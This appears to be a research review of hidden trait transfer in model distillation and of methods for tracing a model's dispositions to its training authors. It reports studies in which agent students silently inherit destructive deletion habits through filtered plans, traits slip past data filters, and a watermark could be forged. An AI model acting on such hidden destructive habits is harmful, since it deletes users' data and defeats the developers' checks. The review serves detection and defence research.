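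Hidden transfer is therefore likely to be weaker when the reward measures word overlap, though no one seems to have tested this. It is more plausible when the reward is based on the probability the student assigns to the reference answer. Such a reward scores each of the author's words in its original context, including the words most characteristic of the author, but it can influence the student only through the student's reasoning.

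### Transfer between model families

Cloud and colleagues' owl numbers did not influence another company's model, while Tang and Yen's science answers influenced models from two other companies. Both results are consistent with the theorem, which guarantees a pull towards the teacher when the starting weights are the same but doesn't rule one out when they differ. In the two-weight example, a student from a third family might happen to connect owls and the number 7 the same way the teacher does.

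Tang and colleagues tested how much each shared property matters. They used small models whose training history is public, fine-tuning teachers to prefer an animal and then training students on numbers the teachers generated. They counted a run as a success only if the student preferred the animal more strongly than every control student did.

| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median gain in successful runs (points) |
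|---|---|---|
| Same model (Pythia) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different size | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Every row has significantly more successes than chance would produce, so teacher and student don't need a common base model. But without one, most runs fail and the successful ones usually gain very little. Cloud and colleagues had as few as five runs for some pairs of models, so they could easily have missed an effect this small. They later loosened their stated requirement slightly, from the same base model in 2025 to the same or "behaviourally matched" base models in *Nature*.

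Some of the signal can cross between models because it isn't specific to either. Tang and colleagues replaced a biased teacher's lists with random ones in which each number occurred as often as before but in no meaningful order. Between copies of the same model, these lists produced 40–92% of the transfer in Pythia but only 5–36% in OLMo, so the order of the numbers mattered more in OLMo.

Students that learned from the teacher's probabilities instead of the numbers it generated picked up the preference in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. Part of the reason is that a teacher with a preference for bears gives the word "bear" a higher probability even in text about something else, and the student copies that probability. When the team hid animal names from the training signal, almost none of the preference passed from the 160-million-parameter Pythia to the 410-million-parameter one.

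None of this fully explains why the gaps in *Imprinting* were so much larger. One likely reason is that prose offers more signals that different models interpret the same way, such as word choice and the order of an argument. Another is that ManagerBench forces a choice between two options on which the students were already divided, so a slight push can change many answers, while a slight push rarely makes owls a model's favourite animal. A shared base model seems to let even arbitrary patterns carry a trait. Without a shared base, transfer depends on what the two models have in common, which may be why the Qwen teachers influenced Granite and the Mistral teachers didn't.

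A failed test with one student also doesn't show that a teacher can't pass its values to other students. Tang and colleagues found that models develop the ability to pass on a preference and the ability to acquire one at different times in training. The 160-million-parameter Pythia passed its preference to much larger models but acquired little from them.

### Agents that delete things

Many developers now distil agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) by training them on records of a stronger agent's work. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) tested whether a dangerous habit can pass from one agent to another through harmless records.

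They trained a teacher model, Llama-3.1-8B, to delete files and accounts, then had it write 400 plans for safe tasks, such as recording a test result. They discarded every plan that mentioned deletion or a similar action and trained a student, a fresh Llama, on the rest. They then gave the student ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where it could delete something or take a reversible step such as archiving it. One control student learned from a teacher trained on random harmless tasks, and another from a teacher trained on the deletion tasks with each destructive action replaced by a reversible one.

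| Model | Destructive first choice (plan only) | Episodes ending in destruction (tools work) |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of teacher trained on random tasks | 16.4% | 5.4% |
| Student of teacher trained on reversible actions | 6.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of destructive teacher | 35.5% | 33.9% |

The controls account for much of the first column. All three teachers wrote short plans that went straight to an action, and a student that learns to act immediately will sometimes choose deletion. When the agents could investigate before acting, the control students stayed much closer to the original, but the destructive teacher's student still destroyed something in a third of episodes.

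Results varied widely between runs. The three students of the destructive teacher chose destruction first in 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8% of trials. The same teachers' plans raised Qwen2.5-7B's rate from 16.2% to 25.5% on average, but one of the three Qwen students became less destructive. A teacher that destroyed things only after a trigger phrase did not pass this behavior on, much like the teachers that refused only on cue.

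The filter may even have helped pass on the habit. It discarded between 39% and 84% of the destructive teacher's plans but almost none of the controls', so the tasks that remained depended on where that teacher tended to delete something. Someone checking the remaining plans one at a time would see nothing wrong with them. The filter can't be the whole explanation, because the habit also passed between larger models whose data it left mostly intact.

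### Can developers prevent it?

Cleaning the data has had little success. Dang and colleagues had another model search the filtered plans for any hint of destruction. It removed one of the 1,200 plans, and the students trained on the rest were no less destructive.

Yanagisawa and colleagues changed the training instead. Their method, liminal training, adds a KL penalty that keeps the student near its starting point early on and then fades:

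loss = imitation loss + λ(t) × KL(original model ‖ student)

In the main experiments, λ stays at 1 for the first of three passes through the data, then falls steadily to zero. The team tested it on the number lists and on maths reasoning written by a teacher instructed to love an animal. The table gives averages over five models.

| Change from the original model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Liminal training |
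|---|---|---|
| Probability of naming the animal, after numbers | +3.0 points | +0.2 |
| Probability of naming the animal, after maths reasoning | +3.3 points | +0.9 |
| Score on maths problems | +23.0 points | +22.2 |

The students kept nearly all of their gains in maths and lost most of the preference. The results were worse for some models. Llama-3-8B gained 27.5 points in maths instead of 34.8, and Gemma-3-4B still became 4 points more likely to name the animal. Paraphrasing the data and freezing some of the student's layers were less reliable.

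Applying the penalty only early in training gave a better balance between doing well at maths and avoiding the unwanted preference than a constant penalty did, and applying it late worked worse. Reinforcement learning with a closeness reward often includes a constant KL penalty, so it may already suppress some hidden transfer, though perhaps not as efficiently as possible.

In Kitkana and Arora's digit experiment, liminal training delayed the transfer but did not prevent it. The student learned more slowly at first, then mostly caught up as the penalty faded, ending at 49% accuracy instead of 55%. Removing the component that pointed towards digit recognition did stop the transfer. But this method requires knowing in advance which trait to block and having data that measures it, so a developer can't use it to block an author's values that they haven't identified.

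Correcting the student afterwards can reduce the teacher's influence without removing it. Tang and Yen applied DPO with 5,000 pairs of safer and less safe answers to students of the original and the harm-accepting Qwen teachers. All the students then avoided harm more often, but a gap remained between the two teachers' students. It shrank from 14.6 to 12.8 points for Qwen2.5 and from 16.6 to 7.0 for Granite. By contrast, after fine-tuning on 5,000 answers from the same safety dataset, every student avoided harm in under 8% of scenarios and complied with harmful requests far more often.

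Changing the teacher has worked better. When Tang and Yen replaced half of the harm-accepting teacher's answers with the original teacher's, Qwen2.5 avoided about as much harm as if the original teacher had written all of them. Granite needed three quarters of the answers replaced to reach the same result. Askin and colleagues used an aligned teacher to further train students that were already misaligned, and the students returned close to their original behaviour under all three training methods.

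Using several authors can also help a developer who doesn't know which one has the problem. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes consensus decoding, a method for cases where several datasets cover the same task and only a minority carry the trait. It stops the trait from showing in the output, although a model trained on an affected dataset still learns it. The method requires most authors to be free of the trait, which a developer can't assume if the authors are all models distilled from the same teacher.

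## How can a disposition be traced to its author?

Replacing one author's answers with another's can remove an unwanted disposition from a student and, if nothing else changes, show where the disposition came from. In an author-swap experiment, a developer trains copies of one model on different authors' answers to the same prompts and compares how the copies behave. A developer who doesn't know the author has to look for traces in the student or its training data, and this evidence is weaker.

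### Swapping the author

Suppose a developer suspects that a model's reference answers changed how often it refuses borderline requests. The experiment would go like this:

1. Choose one starting model and one set of prompts, and measure how often the starting model refuses.
2. Have a cautious author, a permissive author and a neutral author answer every prompt.
3. Keep the prompts that all the authors answered correctly, and pick answers of similar length.
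4. Train several copies of the starting model on each author's answers, changing only the random seed, which sets details such as the order of the examples.
5. Test every copy on the same new prompts, which shouldn't resemble the training prompts.

The results might look like these invented ones:

| Model | Borderline requests refused |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 20% |
| Copies trained on the neutral author's answers | 12% |
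| Copies trained on the cautious author's answers | 18% |
| Copies trained on the permissive author's answers | 8% |

Training copies of the model on a neutral author's answers lowered refusals by 8 points. The drop was 2 points with the cautious author and 12 with the permissive one. This 10-point gap can't come from the starting model or from training in general, because all the copies had both in common. Comparing only the cautious author's copies before and after training would wrongly suggest that this author made the model less cautious, when the author's answers offset 6 points of the drop seen with a neutral author.

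A neutral author is hard to find. Tang and Yen had one, the unaltered model from which they built their two opposed teachers. Real authors such as GPT-4o and Claude differ in hundreds of ways, so swapping one for the other can show that the author matters but not which of its habits is responsible. The starting model's own answers could also serve as a control, but they may understate the effect of training on unfamiliar text.

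Matching the answers also shrinks the dataset. Tang and Yen went from 16,364 questions to 6,943, and the lost questions were presumably the harder ones, where authors have most reason to hedge. The filter also determines what the experiment tests. If it keeps refusals, the copies may simply be imitating refusals they saw, whereas dropping them means that any difference between the copies must have passed through ordinary answers. To match length, having each author write several answers and picking the closest in length is safer than cutting long ones short, since authors often put their caveats at the end.

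When a model is rewarded for closeness to the reference answers, the developer must also keep the similarity measure, reward scaling and KL penalty fixed, because these alone can determine whether a habit of refusing 30% of the time disappears or becomes constant. Swapping authors would also reveal habits that come from the training method, such as the "Certainly!" that Qwen models picked up when trained with BLEU, because copies of the model trained on different authors' references would probably all share them.

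### How many prompts and how many runs?

For two models with refusal rates near p, the number of test prompts each model needs is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / d²

where d is the smallest difference worth detecting. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size d. With p = 0.5 and d = 0.05, n is about 1,570. A test with only 100 prompts can reliably detect a difference of about 20 points. Rare habits need fewer prompts for the same absolute difference: telling a 5% rate from a 10% rate takes about 430.

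The formula assumes that the two models' answers are independent. If both models answer the same prompts, a paired test can require fewer prompts. The share of prompts on which the models behave differently then replaces 2p(1 − p) in the formula. If that share is 20%, about 630 prompts are enough.

The prompts must also be independent of each other, and rewordings of the same question aren't. Suppose a developer makes 1,600 prompts by writing 32 versions of each of 50 questions. If a model's answers to any two versions of a question have a correlation of 0.5, the 1,600 prompts provide only about as much information as 97 independent ones.

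Adding prompts measures a particular copy more precisely, but it reveals nothing about how another copy would have turned out. The three students of the same destructive agent, for example, behaved very differently, and no number of extra trials would have made them agree. With k copies per author and n prompts per copy, the standard error of the difference between two authors is roughly

√(2σ²/k + 2p(1 − p)/(kn))

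where σ is the standard deviation between copies trained on the same author. A larger n shrinks only the part that comes from the prompts. The table assumes that σ is 4 points, which is within the range that Liu and colleagues saw between seeds in their experiments on political opinions.

| Copies per author | Prompts per copy | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,570 | 5.9 |
| 1 | 15,700 | 5.7 |
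| 3 | 1,570 | 3.4 |
| 12 | 400 | 1.9 |
| 12 | 1,570 | 1.7 |

Detecting a 5-point difference requires a standard error of about 1.8 points. Using ten times as many prompts barely reduces the standard error if there is only one copy per author, but with twelve copies per author, 400 prompts are nearly enough.

Tang and Yen's main significance tests compare two students' choices on the same scenarios. A tiny p-value therefore shows that those two students differ, but two students of the same teacher might differ too. Their repeated training runs are better evidence that the teacher caused the difference. In *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026) built five separate teachers for the same task, trained three students on each teacher's answers, and resampled teachers, training runs and test problems together to calculate their margin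 of error. All 15 students beat their controls. Building several teachers matters when researchers have built the teacher themselves, because its training also has a random seed.

A developer who tests 20 dispositions at the 5% level should expect about one false alarm even if the authors are identical. The developer will therefore need to correct for the number of tests or confirm any finding with a fresh set of runs.

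### Recognising an author from text

When nobody knows who wrote the reference answers, the most obvious clue is style. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, collected 11,000 answers from each of five chat models from 2024 and trained a classifier to identify which model wrote an answer. It was right on 97.1% of new answers, compared with 20% for guessing. They then altered the answers to find out which features identified the author.

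| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Complete answers | 97.1% |
| Words only, in random order | 88.9% |
| Formatting only | 73.1% |
| Paraphrases by another model | 91.4% |
| Chinese translations | 91.8% |
| One-paragraph summaries | 58.1% |

Word choice alone is nearly enough to identify which model wrote a text. Sun and colleagues take their results for paraphrases and translations as evidence that models also differ in what they say. But a paraphrase usually keeps the order of points and the level of detail as well as the content, so these may also help explain the results.

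Student models inherit much of their author's recognisable style. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a Qwen base model on answers by Llama and another on answers by Gemma, and a classifier could tell the two copies apart 98.9% of the time. This is a small experiment in swapping the author, but it measures whether the author's influence is recognisable, not what the copies are disposed to do. When two different base models were fine-tuned on the same ChatGPT dialogues, a classifier could tell them apart only 59.8% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing, so the author seems to influence style more than the base model does.

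Telling two students apart is much easier than identifying their teachers, because a classifier can be trained on the students' own text. Wadhwa and colleagues trained a classifier on text by five candidate teachers and applied it to the teachers' students, all copies of the small model GPT-2. Using part-of-speech patterns, it identified the right teacher 51–71% of the time, depending on the task, compared with 20% by guessing. Two other methods were almost useless: measuring simple similarity between the student's text and the teacher's, and checking which teacher gave the student's text the highest probability. The results might be better with stronger students, since GPT-2 can't reproduce much of what a modern teacher does.

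A classifier of this kind also has to choose from its list, even if the real author isn't on it. When Sun and colleagues left Grok out of the classifier's training, it attributed 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT. Grok may have learned from ChatGPT's text, or ChatGPT's style may just be the closest to a default. "Certainly" is among the most characteristic ChatGPT words in their data, so an investigator who noticed Qwen's new opener could easily have blamed ChatGPT for it.

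### Comparing a student with its earlier self

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, get much better results by using an earlier version of the student. They take each candidate teacher's answers to a set of prompts and calculate

score = average log P(token | student) − average log P(token | earlier version)

The teacher whose answers have gained the most probability is the most likely author. The subtraction is necessary because some text is easy for any model to predict. It raised the number of correct identifications from 2 to 19 among 19 students the team had trained, even though the test and training prompts came from different collections. The method also picked DeepSeek-R1 from ten candidates for all seven public models known to have learned from R1. In a further test on a small Qwen model, 32 training examples were enough for the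 right teacher to rank first.

The method has serious weaknesses. It needs the student's token probabilities and a suitable earlier version, which outsiders often don't have. When the team used only R1's final answers, without its written reasoning, accuracy on the public models fell to zero. Many companies hide their models' reasoning, which makes their models hard to test as candidate teachers. The method was also right for only two of four students when the teacher, Llama, had unusual instructions to write its answers to a special template.

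Showing that any of the candidates taught a student is also harder than choosing the best match among them. Rawat and colleagues require the leading candidate to beat the runner-up by a minimum margin, since with about 200 prompts even a trivial lead can be statistically significant. Their test missed six of the seven students that had learned from Llama, whose answers contain no long reasoning. When they set the margin using other teachers and then removed the true teacher from the list, the test wrongly identified another candidate as the teacher in 5 of 19 cases.

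An answer in real training data can have more than one author. Rawat and colleagues don't know which model their method would name if one wrote the answers and another reworded them. This matters for tracing values because the rewriter also affected how Tang and Yen's students weighed harm, in some cases more than the teacher did.

### Watermarks in reference answers

An author who expects others to train on its answers can mark them in advance. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) mainly studies a scheme in which a secret key and the two preceding tokens select a quarter of the vocabulary before each new token, and the model is made more likely to choose from that quarter. In 10,000 tokens of ordinary text, about 2,500 would fall in the selected quarter, with a standard deviation of 43, so a count of 2,700 or more would arise by chance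 only about twice in a million tries.

A student that trains on watermarked text picks up a faint version of the same preference. Sander and colleagues fine-tuned a 7B Llama model on 100,000 instructions and answers, some of them watermarked. With access to the student's token probabilities, they detected the watermark with a p-value below 10⁻⁵ when only 5% of the training text carried it. They needed about 10% when they could see only the student's output. An author who had kept the exact answers it supplied could detect the watermark at 1% with either kind of access.

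Without precautions, the test produces false alarms. If an investigator prompts a model with watermarked text, the model may repeat parts of it, and the repeated parts carry the watermark. Sander and colleagues found average p-values below 10⁻³⁰ for a model that had never trained on watermarked text. The problem disappeared when they counted each combination of tokens only once and ignored combinations already in the prompt.

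A second round of fine-tuning on human-written text also weakened the evidence, from a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁵ to about 10⁻⁸. Students trained on English text gave overwhelming evidence in English but much weaker evidence in other languages, with a p-value of about 0.01 in the weakest case. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) likewise reports that students can learn to write watermarked text but lose the ability after fine-tuning on ordinary text. It also points out that someone could train a model to imitate another company's watermark and then produce damaging text that appears to come from that company.

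These results all come from fine-tuning. Training on a reward such as BLEU would probably pass on much less of a watermark, as with other hidden signals. People who write reference answers can't embed a watermark unless they secretly paste in a watermarked model's output.

### Looking for the trait itself

An investigator may care more about what a student model will learn from the answers than about who wrote them. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* describes SALVE, a method for identifying a hidden trait in the training data before anyone trains a student on it.

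SALVE relies on the fact that a teacher's instructions leave a statistical trace in everything it writes. Let s* be the instruction the teacher received, such as to love cats, and s any other instruction. If the original model has to predict the teacher's answers while following s, its average loss is

loss(s) = constant + KL(p(· | s*) ‖ p(· | s))

The KL term measures how far the model's probabilities under s are from those under s*. It is never negative, and it is zero when s is the teacher's own instruction. So the instruction that best predicts the data should be the one that produced it.

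Nobody can try every possible instruction, so SALVE first searches for 128 vectors that work like an instruction but aren't words. It then puts these vectors where the model's instructions normally go and prompts the model to write out its instructions. The model's replies are unreliable, so SALVE builds the text one sentence at a time and keeps the versions that best predict the training data.

The researchers tried this on lists of numbers written by a Qwen model they had told to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls. SALVE named the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts, while the best earlier method did so in 7. It also recovered animals from data that had hardly changed the students trained on it, so finding a trait in the data doesn't prove that a student acquired it. Two small changes to the training method made the same kind of data influence students that had seemed immune, so a student's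 failure to acquire a trait doesn't prove that the data lacks it either.

SALVE also gave some useful results on real preference data. The researchers used selection methods from other work to take subsets of an existing collection that favored sycophancy or misalignment. For most of the models they tried, at least one of three attempts produced an instruction from which a second model could guess the trait. Randomly chosen data almost always gave generic instructions. But the recovered text can contain invented details, such as a warning about carbohydrates in an instruction about flattery. The method was also much less reliable when the researchers had altered the teacher's internal activity instead of instructing it. A real author's caution or politics doesn't come from a one-line instruction, so it may be closer to this harder case.

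Zhang and colleagues infer how a teacher model was trained from its answers to unrelated questions. They start from a public model and look for prompts on which it is almost evenly split between two ordinary words. One prompt asks how a lobster and a heart might appear in the same story, then offers a choice of "jacket" or "tie". The public model gave "tie" a 50.4% chance, but a version trained on code chose "jacket". When two words are almost equally likely, even a slight change to the model can flip the answer, so thousands of answers together form a record of how training changed it, which the researchers call a behavioural shadow.

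To test whether the record was useful, the researchers trained a fresh copy of the public model on 5,664 of the coding model's one-word choices. The copy solved 51.2% of a set of programming problems. A control copy trained on the same words, shuffled among the prompts, solved 45.9%. Training on a science-trained model's choices helped with science questions but not with code, so the effect wasn't a general benefit of extra training.

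This test measured ability rather than values, and it requires a teacher and student that started from the same known model. But the near-tie prompts, on which that model was undecided, might also help identify an author. An investigator could give them to a student and several candidate teachers and see whose choices the student shares. Zhang and colleagues didn't try this, and it would presumably fail if the candidates came from different model families.

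### Why naming the teacher isn't enough

Identifying a model's teacher doesn't show whether a particular disposition came from that teacher. Rawat and colleagues' method correctly picked R1 as the teacher of DeepSeek's six distilled models. Yet in one large test those models hardly ever avoided the political prompts that R1 avoided, and their poor handling of harmful requests may not come from R1.

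A shared disposition is stronger evidence of inheritance when fewer models have it. Suppose there is an even chance that a student inherited a disposition from its known teacher, and that a student which didn't inherit it is as likely to have it as any other model. If 80% of models decline to say which party they would vote for, finding that the student also declines raises the chance of inheritance only from 50% to 56%. If just 2% of models give a particular stock refusal about Tiananmen Square, finding it in the student raises the chance to 98%. Ordinary caution and politeness are therefore much harder to trace than an eccentric habit, even though they affect far more answers.

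A developer who has the training data can determine whether a disposition came from a suspected author by replacing that author's answers, retraining the same starting model several times and checking whether the disposition disappears. An outsider can rarely do this for a commercial model, because companies seldom publish the starting model or the training prompts.

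## How can it be traced to particular training answers?

Suppose a developer wants to know which reference answers taught a model to hedge. The developer could remove or replace one answer at a time and retrain the model, but doing this for every example in Tulu 3 would take 939,344 training runs, and the effect of one answer would be too small to distinguish from the variation between random seeds. Data attribution methods instead estimate the results of such experiments from an already trained model.

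### Estimating one answer's influence

An influence function estimates how much a behaviour would change if one training answer counted slightly more. The behaviour has to be a number, φ, such as the model's log probability of hedging on a set of test questions. For a training answer z, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, give the estimate as

influence(z) = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

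Here ℓ(z) is the model's loss on the answer, which is high when the model assigns the answer a low probability. The gradients ∇ℓ(z) and ∇φ list how fast the loss and the behaviour change as each weight increases, and ᵀ makes ∇φ a row so that the product is a single number. The Hessian H is a matrix describing how the average training loss curves around the trained weights. Its inverse accounts for how the other answers would counteract the change in weights caused by this one.

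Removing one answer z from the n training answers changes φ by about −influence(z)/n. Replacing z with a new answer z′ changes φ by about (influence(z′) − influence(z))/n.

For a model with 7 billion weights, H would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so researchers use approximations such as EK-FAC. A cheaper method leaves H out altogether:

gradient similarity(z) = −∇φ · ∇ℓ(z)

Many researchers also divide by the lengths of the two gradients, which gives a cosine and stops answers with unusually large gradients from dominating the ranking.

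An invented model with two weights, u and v, shows how the scores differ. Its caution is u on everyday questions and u + v on medical questions. The behaviour φ is its caution on medical questions. The model trains on two everyday answers, with caution 0 and 0.4, and two medical answers, with caution 0.4 and 1. The loss is half the squared difference between the model's caution and the answer's. After training, the model's caution on each kind of question equals the average of the answers, so u = 0.2 and u + v = 0.7.

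On the most cautious medical answer, the model is 0.3 too low, so ∇ℓ = (−0.3, −0.3). The Hessian for these four answers has rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5), and its inverse has rows (2, −2) and (−2, 4). Since ∇φ = (1, 1), ∇φᵀH⁻¹ = (0, 2), and the influence is −(0 × −0.3 + 2 × −0.3) = 0.6. Removing the answer should therefore lower medical caution by 0.6/4 = 0.15.

| Answer | Gradient similarity | Influence | Estimated change if removed | Actual change if removed |
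|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday, caution 0 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyday, caution 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Medical, caution 0.4 | −0.6 | −0.6 | +0.15 | +0.3 |
| Medical, caution 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.15 | −0.3 |

The everyday answers have no influence on medical caution, because v adjusts to cancel any change in u. Gradient similarity does not capture this adjustment because it measures only what one training step on an answer would do.

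The influence estimates are half the true effects because the formula assumes a tiny change, and removing one of two medical answers is a large one. With 100 medical answers, the error would be about 1%. Replacing the most cautious answer with another author's answer that has a caution of 0.4 gives an estimate of (−0.6 − 0.6)/4 = −0.3, which is exact because the number of medical answers stays the same.

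The theory fits language models less well because its derivation assumes that training has reached the single lowest point of the loss, and a real network has no such point. The scores are therefore predictions, and the way to check them is to retrain the model.

### Influence under a closeness reward

With a closeness reward, the model never trains on the reference itself. For a prompt x with reference r, one update changes the behaviour by about

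Δφ ≈ η ∇φ · E[A(y, r) ∇log π(y|x)]

where η is the learning rate, π(y|x) is the model's probability of giving answer y, and A(y, r) is the advantage of that answer when r is the reference. The gradient ∇log π(y|x) is the direction that makes y more probable, and E averages over the answers the model samples. *Behavior Injection* (2025) analyses the effect of a single GRPO step in a similar way, assuming that each batch of samples serves for one update and that the KL penalty is small.

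The reference appears only in A. If another author's reference r′ takes its place, the effect of the update changes by

η ∇φ · E[(A(y, r′) − A(y, r)) ∇log π(y|x)]

The sampled answers and their gradients are the same for both authors, so switching references changes the update only if it changes how the samples score relative to each other. Raising all the scores equally leaves the advantages, and therefore the update, unchanged. The reward also can't reinforce an author's habit of opening with a joke if none of the samples contains one.

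The formula simplifies for a model that either hedges, with probability p, or doesn't. Let φ be the log odds of hedging, and let d be the extra reward for hedging when the reference hedges. If the advantage is the reward minus its average, one update raises φ by ηp(1 − p)d. Supervised fine-tuning on the same reference raises φ by η(1 − p). The table uses d = 0.2.

| How often the model hedges | Rise from fine-tuning | Rise from the closeness reward |
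|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50η | 0.050η |
| 10% | 0.90η | 0.018η |
| 1% | 0.99η | 0.002η |

Fine-tuning has the largest effect when the author's habit is new to the model, which is when the closeness reward has almost none. Dividing by the standard deviation, as standard GRPO does, reduces this difference but doesn't remove it. The same reference could also have very different effects at the start and end of training, because if early updates make hedging more common, there will be more hedged samples to reward later.

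### Can the scores find a planted habit?

*Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) describes using approximate attribution to choose which sampled answers a model should learn from during reinforcement learning. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) tested whether attribution scores are reliable under GRPO by training a habit with a known cause into a model. Nautiyal used a few fine-tuning examples to teach Qwen2.5-1.5B to answer the made-up word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT", then gave a bonus to some of the samples containing "QZXBT" early in the GRPO stage.

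The bonus strengthened the habit. In an earlier version of the experiment with nearly the same design, retraining without the rewarded samples weakened the habit by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing the same number of random samples had no effect. The attribution scores picked out rewarded samples at more than four times the rate of chance, but ranking the training steps by gradient size, with no information about the habit, worked about as well. The bonus had created differences in reward within groups of samples, and only groups with such differences produce an update. Among the steps that had produced an update during the bonus period, no score clearly beat random choice.

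Scoring individual answers did not reliably separate those with the habit from those without it. In one trained model, after an adjustment for fluency, the score ranked an answer with the habit above one without it 62% of the time. With freshly sampled answers from the same model, that fell to 53%, close to the 50% expected by chance. The gradient of the "QZXBT" token alone was more consistent and pointed in the expected direction in all three training runs, so tracing single tokens may work better than tracing whole answers.

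A reward for closeness to the reference answer could easily cause the same confusion as Nautiyal's bonus, though the bonus was a different kind of reward. An attribution score might pick out the references whose sampled answers happened to earn the most varied rewards, whether or not that variation had anything to do with hedging.

### Persona vectors

A developer would rather find troublesome answers before training than after it. Persona vectors, which Chen and co-authors introduced in 2025, are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to character traits such as sycophancy. Chen and co-authors used them to identify fine-tuning data that would shift a model towards a trait. The score, as Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) give it in *Concept Influence*, is

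projection difference = v · (a(x, y) − a(x, y′))

where v is the trait's vector, a is the model's internal activity, y is the training answer and y′ is the model's own answer to the same prompt. A cautious reference scores near zero for caution if the model would have been just as cautious anyway.

Kowal and colleagues show that this is a rough approximation to influence that leaves out the Hessian and another large matrix. Scoring 1,000 examples took 142 seconds, compared with 1,161 seconds for influence functions. A version that also leaves out y′ took 57 seconds.

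They checked the scores by removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining, which made the models substantially less malicious. Their four training sets were half harmless and half flawed, with flaws such as bad medical advice or insecure code. The fast scores did well when the training data resembled the test questions, but on mathematical mistakes the fastest one sometimes failed to find the harmful examples at all.

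Kowal and colleagues also tested human-written answers from the OpenAssistant conversations. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its score on a conversation benchmark from 38 to 67, and its malice score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% that the fastest method ranked safest also gave 67 on the benchmark, with a malice score of 0.8. This is a modest success because the model was never very malicious, but it suggests that the method isn't limited to artificial data.

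A persona vector can also fix a weakness of ordinary influence functions, which often pick out training examples that share an answer's subject instead of its trait. In one example, a model recommended violent revenge and also mentioned identity checks and free speech. Ordinary influence functions traced the answer to training examples about legal terms, tax relief and food. When Kowal and colleagues calculated influence on the vector for malice, the leading themes were conspiracy theories, criminality and historical oppression.

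### Tracing habits in annotators' choices

Developers can score annotators' choices between answers in the same way. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, took 15,000 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset and reversed either 6.56% of the choices to favour longer answers or 4.17% to favour more sycophantic ones. They trained a reward model on the result, then calculated which comparisons made it worse at predicting a small set of unbiased choices. A reversed choice scored as more harmful than an untouched one 80% of the time for length and 71% for sycophancy.

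The method also found likely labelling errors in the original data. People judged 47 of the 100 choices that looked most harmful to be mislabelled, compared with 13 of 100 random ones. Reversing harmful-looking choices and retraining made the reward model more accurate on the unbiased sets, but Min and colleagues didn't test whether a chatbot trained with it would behave differently.

The unbiased set needs only about 50 comparisons, but it has to resemble the training data. A set from another source gave an accuracy of 62%. The computation is manageable for a dataset of this kind. Min and colleagues compressed each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes, which took 11 hours for 100,000 comparisons. Calculating all the influences then took 92 seconds.

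Influence functions require a developer to name the habit first. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, look for habits nobody has named. They convert the two answers in each comparison to vectors, subtract one from the other, and train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that expresses each difference as a combination of a few features. A language model describes each feature in words, and a regression estimates how it affects the annotators' choices when length is held constant. These are some of the results for refusing, hedging and taking sides:

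| Dataset | What the answer does | Effect on its chance of being chosen (points) |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Engages with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts a definite opinion | −8 |
| PRISM | Keeps a neutral, formal tone | +9 |
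| Reddit | Gives a definite, unqualified answer | +8 |

Users of LMArena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers, voted strongly against refusals, often in favour of unsafe answers. Anthropic's annotators preferred answers that refused unsafe requests, so a developer who mixes the two datasets is training a model on contradictory preferences.

Movva and colleagues reversed the LMArena choices that most clearly went against a refusal and retrained a reward model. After 1,000 reversals, its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would score 25%, and its other scores barely changed. This is good evidence that those choices had led the reward model to score refusals lower. As with the Anthropic data, the check covered only the reward model.

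### From an unwanted behaviour to its authors

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, by Xiao and Aranguri (2026), traces a fault in a published chat model back to its training data. After fine-tuning, OLMo 2 7B refused harmful requests. After DPO, it still refused a plain request to spread false information about a competitor, but complied 95% of the time when the same request included a 50-word limit.

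Twenty language models wrote the answers for the DPO stage, and GPT-4o graded them to pick the preferred ones. Xiao and Aranguri took 150 prompts that showed the fault and averaged the difference in internal activity between the model's compliant and refusing answers. They then ranked the 378,000 training pairs by how closely the difference between the preferred and rejected answers matched this average. In the top pairs, the preferred answer complied with a dubious request and the rejected one refused. Xiao and Aranguri changed the data in three ways and repeated the DPO stage after each change.

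| Change to the training pairs | Fall in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the top 30,000 | 63% |
| Swap the preferred and rejected answers in the top 30,000 | 78% |
| Remove every pair with an answer by any of four authors | 84% |

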